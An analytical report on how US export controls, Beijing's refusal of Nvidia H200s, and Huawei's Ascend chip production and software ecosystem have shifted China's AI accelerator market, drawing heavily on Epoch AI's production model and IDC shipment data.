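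The way Chinese officials managed the approvals suggests that protecting domestic suppliers mattered more to them than their cybersecurity concerns about American chips. A government mainly worried about hidden flaws in a chip would have little reason to ask buyers whether a local product could do the same job, and it would not let each of its largest internet companies import 10,000 of the chips.

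Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post in July saw the limited approvals as a compromise. They said the H200s would ease a shortage of chips for training the most advanced models while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, similarly argued a week later that China was "buying time" for a fuller move to domestic chips. Both assessments came before Xu's claim and concern the longer trend.

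Beijing's behaviour fits the theory behind the American decision. The Trump administration thought that Nvidia's chips would take customers from Huawei and reduce its motivation. If Beijing agreed, it had good reason to keep most of the chips out. It let in enough to relieve the worst bottleneck without threatening Huawei's sales.

The timing of Nvidia's decline is also weak evidence that Beijing's policy contributed to it. On half-year estimates from IDC's data, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 18% between the first and second halves of 2025, and by about 32% in the first half of 2026. The steeper fall came after Washington had started to loosen its rules and Beijing had started to tighten its own. But distributors may have kept selling H20s from stock for months after the April 2025 ban, so some of the decline in 2026 could be a delayed effect of US policy.

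### How Chinese software moved to Ascend

Pressure from Beijing would have achieved little if Chinese developers could run their models only on Nvidia's chips. For years, CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, was the main reason to expect this dependence.

Most developers describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch rather than writing instructions for the chip themselves. The framework breaks the work into standard operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and passes each one to a kernel, a small program tuned for a particular kind of chip. Nvidia and its users have spent almost two decades building kernels and other tools on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A single missing or slow kernel can hold up a whole model, so engineers moving one to Huawei's Ascend chips have to find or write an equivalent kernel in CANN, Huawei's platform, for every operation the model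 uses, check that it gives the same results, and tune it until it runs fast enough.

This work is much easier for inference than for training. Inference runs in one direction, from request to answer, so it has fewer operations to convert, and they rarely change. In training, the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight, and thousands of them must exchange results for weeks without the run failing. Researchers also keep changing the model's design, and each change can require new kernels.

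DeepSeek divided the work on its V4 model this way. It trained V4 on Nvidia chips but used Huawei's 950PR for inference, as it confirmed in April 2026. Tencent had said in September 2025 that it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to domestic hardware, but it said so one day after Beijing's ban, when Chinese companies had good reason to sound enthusiastic. Even if Tencent could run its models on Chinese chips, it may not have preferred to.

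Converting a model costs about the same however many chips will run it. A company that serves a model from 100,000 chips therefore spends about a hundredth as much per chip on engineers' salaries as one that uses 1,000. As demand shifted towards inference, and towards a few popular models with enormous numbers of users, conversion became cheap per chip. When DeepSeek converts a model that other companies can download, they also benefit from much of that work.

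Huawei also made the work easier by publishing the source code of CANN in August 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025). Outside engineers could then read the code, fix faults and add kernels without waiting for Huawei. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), published on the day of Xu's claim, reported that Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model. Huawei is some way from that goal, and developers told the Financial Times in the spring that the difficulty of working with CANN raised their costs.

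According to Caixin Global, some of Huawei's domestic rivals, including Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlun, have made their chips compatible with CUDA. Their customers can leave Nvidia and keep most of their existing programs. Customers who switch to Huawei have to give up those programs, so Huawei's growth is better evidence than its rivals' growth that dependence on CUDA has weakened.

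The controls contributed to this shift by making Nvidia an unreliable supplier. As long as a company could count on buying Nvidia's next chip, it had little reason to pay engineers to rewrite working software for another supplier's chips. But the US banned sales of the A800 and H800 to China within about a year, and it banned the H20 and then allowed it again within a few months. After that, even a company that preferred Nvidia had good reason to convert its software in case it lost access again. The converted software remained usable when Nvidia's chips returned, which helps explain why permission to sell the H200 in 2026 could not simply restore the market of 2022.

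### What Huawei did for itself

Huawei's gains also depended on having chips to sell. It expected to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times, and the 950PR entered mass production in the spring. Analysts told the Associated Press in June that the Ascend 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, though the 950DT performs about half as many operations per second. Huawei makes up part of the difference with its SuperPoDs. According to Caixin Global, a SuperPoD with 384 Ascend 910Cs can process nearly twice as much as Nvidia's equivalent, but uses more energy.

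These improvements made it practical for Beijing to refuse American chips. If Huawei had offered only a slow chip with unusable software, a ban on Nvidia's products would have hurt China's AI companies far more, and officials would probably have hesitated to impose one. He Hui, semiconductor research director at the consultancy Omdia, said in June 2026 that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities". She was describing the longer trend, three months before Xu spoke.

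Huawei's own merits still explain less of its growth than its press coverage suggests, because other suppliers grew as well. IDC's totals imply that all suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei, most of them Chinese, shipped an average of about 500,000 accelerators per half-year in 2025 and about 760,000 in the first half of 2026, a rise of about 50%. Huawei's shipments rose by about 40% on the same basis. If superior chips or software had been the main cause, Huawei should have grown much faster than its domestic rivals. Their similar growth suggests a shared cause, such as the loss of Nvidia's products or pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese.

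### What would have happened without the controls

China has aimed to build its own chip industry since 2014, and Huawei launched Ascend in 2018, the year before the United States put the company on its restricted list. Caixin Global reports that the early Ascend 910 outperformed the mainstream Nvidia chips of its day. Even so, Nvidia held about 95% of the market before the controls, according to Huang.

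State support and a fast chip had not been enough for Huawei, partly because it lacked large commercial customers. Such customers pay for a new chip, but they also find its faults, write software for it and give the designer a reason to build the next version. Chinese internet companies had no incentive to do this for Huawei while they could buy better-supported chips from Nvidia. Because the export controls applied to the whole country, they gave all of Huawei's potential customers that incentive at once.

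There is another explanation for Huawei's small share in those years. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so it may have been short of chips as well as buyers. An unrestricted Huawei competed with an unrestricted Nvidia for less than two years, too short a time to show who would have won. "Without the controls" can therefore mean several things:

| If the United States had imposed | Nvidia would have sold | Huawei would have made its chips | Huawei's probable share in 2026 |
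|---|---|---|---|
| No controls on either company | Its best chips | At TSMC, with foreign memory | Lower than in reality, but with better chips |
| Controls on Huawei alone | Its best chips | At SMIC | Much lower |
| The actual rules, without the H20 ban of 2025 | H20s, without interruption | At SMIC | Slightly lower, or similar if Beijing had acted anyway |

The last column is guesswork, but the reasoning behind the second row is fairly strong. Huawei would have had weaker chips, less mature software and few willing customers, while Nvidia sold its full range. This case matters most for judging the 2022 and 2023 rules, and it suggests that they did a lot to raise Huawei's share. The first row is much less certain, because with access to TSMC, Huawei might have become a serious competitor on its own.

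All three rows also depend on what Beijing would have done without the controls. It may always have meant to push Nvidia out once Chinese chips were good enough, as its goal from 2014 suggests, in which case the controls mostly affected the timing. Or it might have gone on tolerating Nvidia if the controls had not convinced it that Washington could cut off supplies at any moment. The Associated Press gives some support to the second account, reporting that Chinese chipmakers rushed towards self-sufficiency after the restrictions began in 2019. But before then China had no adequate substitute for Nvidia's chips, so its earlier tolerance is a poor guide to what it would have done once it had one.

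The refusal of the H200 fits both accounts, so it is hard to credit or blame US policy alone for Huawei's position. Until mid-2025, US rules probably did the most to create an opening for Huawei. After that, Beijing did more to preserve it, though it might never have wanted or dared to without the earlier US restrictions. Giving each government a percentage of the responsibility would hide that connection.

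The 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong held roughly 1.8 times as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, counting each H200 as about one H100-equivalent. If Beijing had let them into the mainland, Huawei's probable lead in new computing power could have shrunk sharply or disappeared by the end of the year, without any change in the American rules.

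## How much computing power Huawei can supply

With most H200s kept out of China, Chinese AI companies depend heavily on what Huawei can make. Epoch AI published a detailed model of Huawei's output in September 2026, the same month Eric Xu said Ascend had passed Nvidia in China. The model covers the longer trend and doesn't test Xu's claim. It compares Huawei's production with Nvidia's for the whole world, so Huawei can lead in China and still be far behind Nvidia in the model.

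### Output in 2026

Epoch AI thinks that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sets the limit on Huawei's production, so its model begins with memory. It estimates how much Huawei can get from each source, works out how many chips that memory could support, and converts the chips into H100-equivalents. The median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
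|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The last column splits Epoch AI's total among the chips. It counts a 950 of either kind as about 0.51 of an H100. Given the total, that implies about 0.79 for a 910C.

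Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips in the same year, most of them from its two newest generations, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore supplies 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia by Epoch AI's median estimate, and 6% at the top of its range. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip performs between six and seven times as many operations per second.

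Much of Huawei's output in 2026 uses foreign memory that Chinese companies bought before the United States banned sales of advanced HBM in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that they had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei used about 122 million gigabytes in chips it made by the end of 2025, if one in five chips failed during assembly. At the same failure rate, the remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 working 910Cs, which need 128 gigabytes each. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025.

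By the figures in the table, the 910C makes up 29% of Huawei's chips but 39% of its computing power. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will have to replace that computing power in 2027 just to match its 2026 output.

### How lithography limits each chip

A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors it holds, and SMIC cannot pack them as tightly as TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. US controls keep SMIC from buying the best lithography machines, so it has to print each pattern in several passes. Every extra pass slows production, raises the cost and makes faults more likely.

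Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage until at least 2030. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, and TSMC is also moving to finer processes. China is trying to build its own advanced lithography machines, but Epoch AI doubts it will have them before 2030.

Huawei could make up for sparse transistors with larger logic dies. The trouble is that a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, then:

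share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor. If 70% of these worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density.

The same formula helps explain the design of the Ascend 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of these dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. For the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect density in the phone example, 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. SMIC would get about twice as much computing power from each wafer by making 950s, even though each 950 is slower than a 910C. SMIC's real defect density may be quite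 different, but smaller dies would have an advantage at any density.

### How memory limits the number of strong chips

Huawei designed the 950PR to avoid the shortage of HBM. The chip's memory transfers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. The headline of TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) describes this memory as HBM. Epoch AI infers from the memory's speed and a purported photograph of the chip that it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was already mass-producing LPDDR at the start of 2026. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for prefill, the first stage of inference, because slow memory matters least there.

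Huawei can't make the same compromise with the 950DT, because that chip is meant for training and decode. Epoch AI assumes that the version made in 2026 has four 24-gigabyte stacks of HBM. For 320,000 chips, Huawei would need almost 1.3 million good stacks, plus more to cover losses in assembly. The estimate that smugglers supply a quarter of them is weak. Epoch AI took the revenue of two distributors of Samsung's memory, treated everything above the usual level as coming from smuggling, and divided it by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, a result it calls speculative.

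Reports since September suggest that the estimate for Chinese HBM is too high. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of 28 October that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. In testing, CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

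The Information reported on 4 November that Huawei had told some buyers of the 960DT, the 950DT's successor, to find their own HBM, according to Stan (2026) in *HBM smuggling*. The Information also described how smugglers bring the memory into China inside decoy processors and through Hong Kong. If buyers can get HBM this way, Huawei may make more chips than its own supply would allow, but it would be relying on foreign memory that the controls are supposed to block.

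Huawei and Cambricon have also raised prices sharply, which Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributed in September to the cost of HBM. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Huawei had barely begun to supply the chip, but customers were evidently willing to pay much more for it.

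### Whether 1.5 million chips is too many

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, 800,000 chips, is close to IDC's count of 812,000. Its estimate for 2026 is harder to reconcile with IDC's data. IDC counted 572,000 chips shipped in the first half of the year, so Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more, to reach that estimate. As support, Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million, but the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's model also come from a report of Huawei's plans, so neither figure is independent of the company's own expectations.

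The Financial Times's estimate of $12 billion in revenue for 2026 also suggests a lower number. At the start of the year, a 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan and a 910C about 90,000, according to a Reuters report cited in Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). At those prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's model would bring in about $12.5 billion, not counting the far more expensive 950DTs. The comparison is rough because large customers may get discounts and the newspaper based its estimate on early orders.

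The 950DT is the most doubtful part of the total. On Xu's timetable, Huawei may not supply it in volume until early 2027. If Huawei delivers none of the 320,000 in 2026, its output falls to 1.18 million chips, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese buyers would notice losing nearly a fifth of Huawei's computing power, but Huawei's total would only fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 3.1%.

### Forecasts to 2030

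For later years Epoch AI first asks what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, of how many silicon wafers CXMT will devote to HBM: 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It gives Huawei 75% of this memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. The model then adds other sources of memory in separate scenarios:

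| Year | Source of memory | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All sources | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM, plus ten times as much smuggled | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030 | Chinese HBM, with very fast growth | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

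The smuggling scenario is deliberately extreme. Huawei would have to buy over $40 billion of smuggled memory in a year at $15 a gigabyte. Reuters' sources in Popa say memory on the unofficial market costs several times the normal price. The forecast for 2030 assumes that China's wafer output for HBM grows 18-fold in four years. Epoch AI calls the forecast a back-of-the-envelope calculation and bases it on a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

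Epoch AI also splits the gap between the companies into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore supply nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese-made HBM. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to about 9 times as it introduces faster processors, so the total gap is still about 100 times. If these estimates are right, the main constraint on Huawei will begin to shift from memory to the processors that SMIC can make, and more HBM alone will no longer be enough.

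The forecasts for 2028 leave out chips like the 950PR, which need no HBM and provide over 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of these chips a year at the same performance, they would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents to the 1 million forecast for 2028. Huawei's output would then equal about 1.4% of Nvidia's. A faster successor would raise that figure, but Huawei's output would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's.

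Huawei's plans have become more ambitious. In September 2025, it promised three new series of Ascend chips, the 950, 960 and 970, over the following three years. A year later, it moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), an account of the keynote speech at Huawei Connect. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in the same presentation that supply could not keep up with demand.

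While HBM is scarce, a faster chip doesn't necessarily increase the total computing power Huawei can supply. The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Huawei's figures for a system of 4,096 of the 960 chips imply that each performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The memory in one 960DT would be enough for three 950DTs of the 96-gigabyte version, which together would perform about 3,000 trillion. The 960DT is still better for training, because developers need fewer chips and lose less time to communication between them, but it worsens the memory shortage.

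*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work dated 24 September, took the new roadmap into account. It described Huawei's aim as a sevenfold improvement over two generations, compared with fourfold in the full report. The new design does more calculations on lower-precision numbers, which many leading models now use. Somala and Bye still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

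Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its technique for stacking two or more layers of transistors, to get round SMIC's limits. It is starting with phone processors and plans to use the technique in Ascend chips in 2030. In Epoch AI's phone example, about half of two-layer stacks would work, because both layers have to work. For dies of 800 square millimetres, only about 1% would. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser layers in 2028.

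Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 26 November that the company would present the memory at a conference in February 2027. The memory's connection to the processor is twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard. If a Chinese manufacturer could produce it in volume, Epoch AI's forecasts would be too low. A conference paper is still far from volume production, especially while CXMT discards most of the HBM3E it makes.

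### Why some analysts compare the 950 with the H200

Epoch AI says that the Ascend 950 has half the performance of an H100. Yet the analysts cited by ABC News in June 2026, three months before Xu's claim, thought it comparable by some measures to the stronger H200. Convequity, in *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, an investment newsletter, similarly expected the 950 to reach parity with Nvidia's Hopper generation, to which the H100 and H200 belong. The specifications show how both views can be reasonable:

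| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | about 1,000 trillion | about 1,000 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion | No 4-bit mode |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The larger version of the 950DT has slightly more memory than the H200, and its memory is 83% as fast. It can also calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 can't do, and its top speed in that format is almost the same as the H200's in 8-bit. The two chips therefore have similar specifications for a company running a model that works well in 4-bit. For training, which usually needs more precise numbers, the H200 is about twice as fast.

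None of this applies to the memory of the 950PR, the only 950 that Huawei was selling when the analysts spoke. Huawei claims that its 950PR card has 2.8 times the performance of an H20, according to TrendForce. The advantage in raw 8-bit speed is larger, at about 3.4 times. But the H20's memory is two and a half times as fast as the 950PR's, so the H20 should do better in decode.

Huawei's total output also looks larger relative to Nvidia's when measured by memory speed. In Epoch AI's calculation, which counts only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% when measured by operations per second. Applying the same memory-speed method to all 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 gives between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's output. The choice of measure therefore affects the result more than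 most of the uncertainties in the production figures do, but Huawei is far behind on both measures.

Epoch AI found that the 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. It assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which has twice the memory speed, so both would deliver 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar. But in September Reuters reported a price of over $37,000 for the 950DT, at which it delivers about 0.11, roughly half as much as the B300. Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300, though, and may have to pay a smuggler far more than $40,000 for one, so the 950DT could still be a good deal in China, though not elsewhere.

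Convequity was more optimistic about later chips and expected the 960 to match Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. The 960DT should exceed Blackwell's memory speed, at 9.6 terabytes a second compared with 8. But Epoch AI doesn't expect any Ascend chip to come close to Blackwell in operations per second until the 970 arrives in late 2028, by which time Nvidia will be two generations further on.

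### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them into one system. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 processors. Huawei's main 2025 system links 384, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192. If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, a full SuperPoD would have the computing power of about 4,100 H100s.

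The links matter because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Within Nvidia's rack, every processor can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them send at once. Huawei achieved this with 384 chips but can't with 8,192. In the larger system, it puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and connects eight of these groups through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested.

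Huawei's published link speeds are little help with this problem. The 950's figure of about 1 terabyte a second in each direction is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but the data may not reach the far end at that speed. Epoch AI would need to know how fast data can pass between the two halves of a full SuperPoD, which Huawei hasn't published.

Some models suit this design better than others, including mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many specialised parts called experts. Each piece of text passes through only a few experts. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip has less to store and calculate. The chips then exchange many very small messages, for which short delays matter more than high bandwidth. Good software could keep most of that traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei's large systems might then perform much better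 than the speed of a single chip suggests.

In a simulation Huawei presented at Huawei Connect, a cluster of 100,000 chips built from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips each made 2.75 times as much use of its computing power as one built from ordinary eight-chip servers, according to 杨. Huawei also said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in the older design. If it took exactly 40%, eliminating it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, at least 64% of the chips' time in the older design would have to be wasted. The simulation also compared Huawei's design with small servers, not with Nvidia's 72-processor racks, so it doesn't show whether Huawei has caught up.

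Larger systems have more parts that can fail and use more electricity. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes how Huawei addressed both problems in the system it unveiled at the conference, by placing the optical links much closer to the processors. Huawei says that 5,500 of the new optical parts replace 48,000 conventional ones, save over 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs without a fault.

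### Training on Ascend

Companies already use Huawei's Ascend chips widely for inference, but there is much less evidence that the chips work well for training. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, and Huawei sent its own engineers to help. DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run, according to Epoch AI, and went back to Nvidia. It later trained V4 on Nvidia chips as well.

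Huawei says the situation has improved. Its keynote speaker, Wang Tao, said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models on Ascend from the start. He did not indicate how many were large or competitive with the best Chinese models, so the number is weak evidence about frontier training. He also said that outsiders now made up 61% of the developers working on CANN. This matters more in the long run because outside users help find the faults that stop large training runs.

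The 950 should also be easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips organised calculations in a way that was incompatible with software for Nvidia's chips. Huawei added support for the method that CUDA uses, although this took up some space on a die that it was trying to make smaller. But Epoch AI thinks that CANN is still years behind CUDA and that Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can get it.

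According to Huawei's summary of the session, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), Xu said that tests of training models on the 950DT had been "pretty good". He said the number of developers training on it would depend on how many chips Huawei could supply, not on how hard it promoted the chips.

Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster with 256,000 chips, which would equal about 129,000 H100s in computing power if the chips are all 950s. If they are all 950DTs, the cluster would use 80% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design company, said at the same session that six or seven Chinese developers would want to train models on this scale over the next two years. To give each of them a cluster of that size, Huawei would need between 1.5 million and 1.8 million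 training chips, at least as many as the Ascend chips of all kinds in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

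## The argument that the controls failed

Critics of the controls can accept that Huawei has too few chips to sell and still think Washington made a costly mistake. They worry about what a competitor becomes once it has a large market almost to itself. In its strongest form, their argument has four steps:

1. The controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.
2. Chinese companies buy from Huawei instead, so Huawei gains revenue and users.
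3. The revenue pays for better chips, and the users help to improve the software.
4. Huawei then competes with Nvidia in other countries.

If every step of the argument holds, the controls delay China by a few years but leave the United States with a stronger rival. The usual proposed remedy is to let Nvidia sell good chips in China so that Huawei sells fewer.

The argument applies only to the limits on finished chips, so someone can support letting Nvidia sell in China again and still want to keep the best lithography machines out of the country.

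### Who makes the argument

Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, made this argument most often. In May 2026 he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, and eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that he blamed the export controls. A month later he told the Associated Press that Nvidia had held about 95% of the market before the controls and had been "competing just fine". According to ABC News, he acknowledged that the United States had since lost its edge there and that its Chinese competitors had become "giants". In September, *Who is Jensen Huang, the Nvidia boss and AI titan* (2026) summarised his view that keeping Nvidia out only speeds up Beijing's move to domestic chips. These remarks all concern the longer trend, and he made the first two before Eric Xu said that Ascend had passed Nvidia.

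Huang had an obvious commercial interest, since Nvidia would have earned billions of dollars from renewed sales. President Trump also listened to him. At an AI conference in Los Angeles in September, Huang took a call from Trump on speakerphone, and Trump endorsed his dismissal of warnings about AI safety. Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. His resignation followed press reports about his private life, one of which had raised national security concerns (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). His commercial interest, ties to Trump and resignation don't affect whether he was right about Huawei.

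David Sacks, a venture capital investor, led the White House's case for selling the H200, arguing that China should be kept on American technology. He had a political interest in defending a decision he had championed. The administration was making this argument by February 2026, well before the autumn reports.

Fox News' *China's routing of Biden in chip war with US* (2026) argued on 24 July that the controls had created "a communist tech giant". Its main evidence was the forecast that Huawei's chip revenue would grow by 60% in 2026. Fox, which has a conservative audience, blamed President Biden, but Trump's first administration put Huawei on the restricted list in 2019, and his second stopped sales of the H20 in 2025. The article also mentioned the opposing view that the controls slowed China down.

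Only a few critics were responding to the autumn reports. On 2 October, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian account of a story in the British technology publication The Register, directly addressed Xu's claim, saying that American restrictions had not stopped Huawei from filling the gap in the Chinese market. On 29 November, Castellano (2026) cited IDC's finding that Nvidia's shipments in China had fallen by 44%. He argued in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls had given Huawei and its domestic rivals a captive market, and therefore a volume of customers that subsidies alone could not buy. Castellano, an investment analyst, was warning American investors about a threat to Nvidia and AMD.

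Huawei's founder and chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, went further than any of the Americans when he asked reporters to thank Trump for him, in an interview that The New York Times published on 26 November. According to *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026), Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at their headquarters the "Trump Corridor", after the president who first tried to cut the company off from advanced chips. Ren said the crackdown had made Huawei "a company of our own country", and he predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips.

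Two days before the interview appeared, a federal jury in New York convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud. Ren had spoken to the newspaper in October, so he was not replying to the verdict. He was talking about American sanctions in general and did not mention Xu's claim or IDC's figures.

His thanks are weak evidence that the sanctions helped. Huawei benefits from looking unharmed whether or not it is, because customers want a supplier that will survive and Washington may hesitate to add controls that seem to backfire. Xu's admission that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand deserves more weight, since it doesn't help the company win orders.

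Antonia Hmaidi, who studies semiconductors at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, has no evident stake in the dispute. She said in June 2026 that Nvidia had "definitely lost significant ground to Huawei", which now led in China. Her assessment supports the first two steps of the argument but leaves open whether Nvidia's losses in China will make Huawei's next chips better.

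### Whether Chinese sales pay for better chips

Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Morgan Stanley, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, expects all Chinese suppliers to earn $21 billion this year, so Huawei's share would be more than half.

These are large sums for a young business, but Huawei doesn't depend on them for its research. The company spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, according to The New York Times. That budget covers everything it makes, including phones and telecoms equipment, and is more than twice the revenue Huawei expects from AI chips. If Huawei put all of this year's $4.5 billion increase into research, its research budget would rise by about a sixth, but much of the increase must go to SMIC and memory suppliers.

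Huawei also funded Ascend for years before many companies bought it. Fox News reports that after the 2023 controls, Beijing told state agencies to buy Huawei's products and gave the company over $1 billion in grants. With this much money from sources other than chip sales, Huawei could probably have kept designing new chips even if it sold few of them.

Huawei's sales in China may matter more for its suppliers than for Huawei itself. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have to build production lines years before they earn anything from them, and a large customer with unfilled orders makes that much less risky. This is a better reason to worry about Huawei's revenue than the research that revenue funds. Even so, more orders won't give SMIC access to the lithography machines that the controls block, and CXMT still has to learn how to make advanced memory with fewer defects.

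### Whether users improve the software

The evidence that users help Huawei is stronger. DeepSeek recently released a set of software components for Ascend, including DeepGEMM-Ascend, a library for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's calculations. According to Huxiu, developers can write to a single Python interface and run the result on either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips, which saves rewriting and debugging. DeepSeek's engineers wrote these tools because DeepSeek uses Ascend, and every other Ascend customer can now benefit from them. Huawei could not easily have hired programmers with the same experience of running one of China's leading models.

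HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, thinks that software was always the main obstacle for Ascend, and that the situation has changed in the past 18 months. It says that new kinds of models have led developers to rely less on features specific to CUDA, and that leading laboratories consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago. HiSilicon has a commercial interest in these claims because it sells the alternative.

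But Nvidia has raised a similar concern with its shareholders, as well as in interviews aimed at Washington. In its August 2026 quarterly report, it warned that its exclusion from China's data-centre market was helping competitors to build larger groups of customers and developers. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such reports, so the warning is less striking than it sounds.

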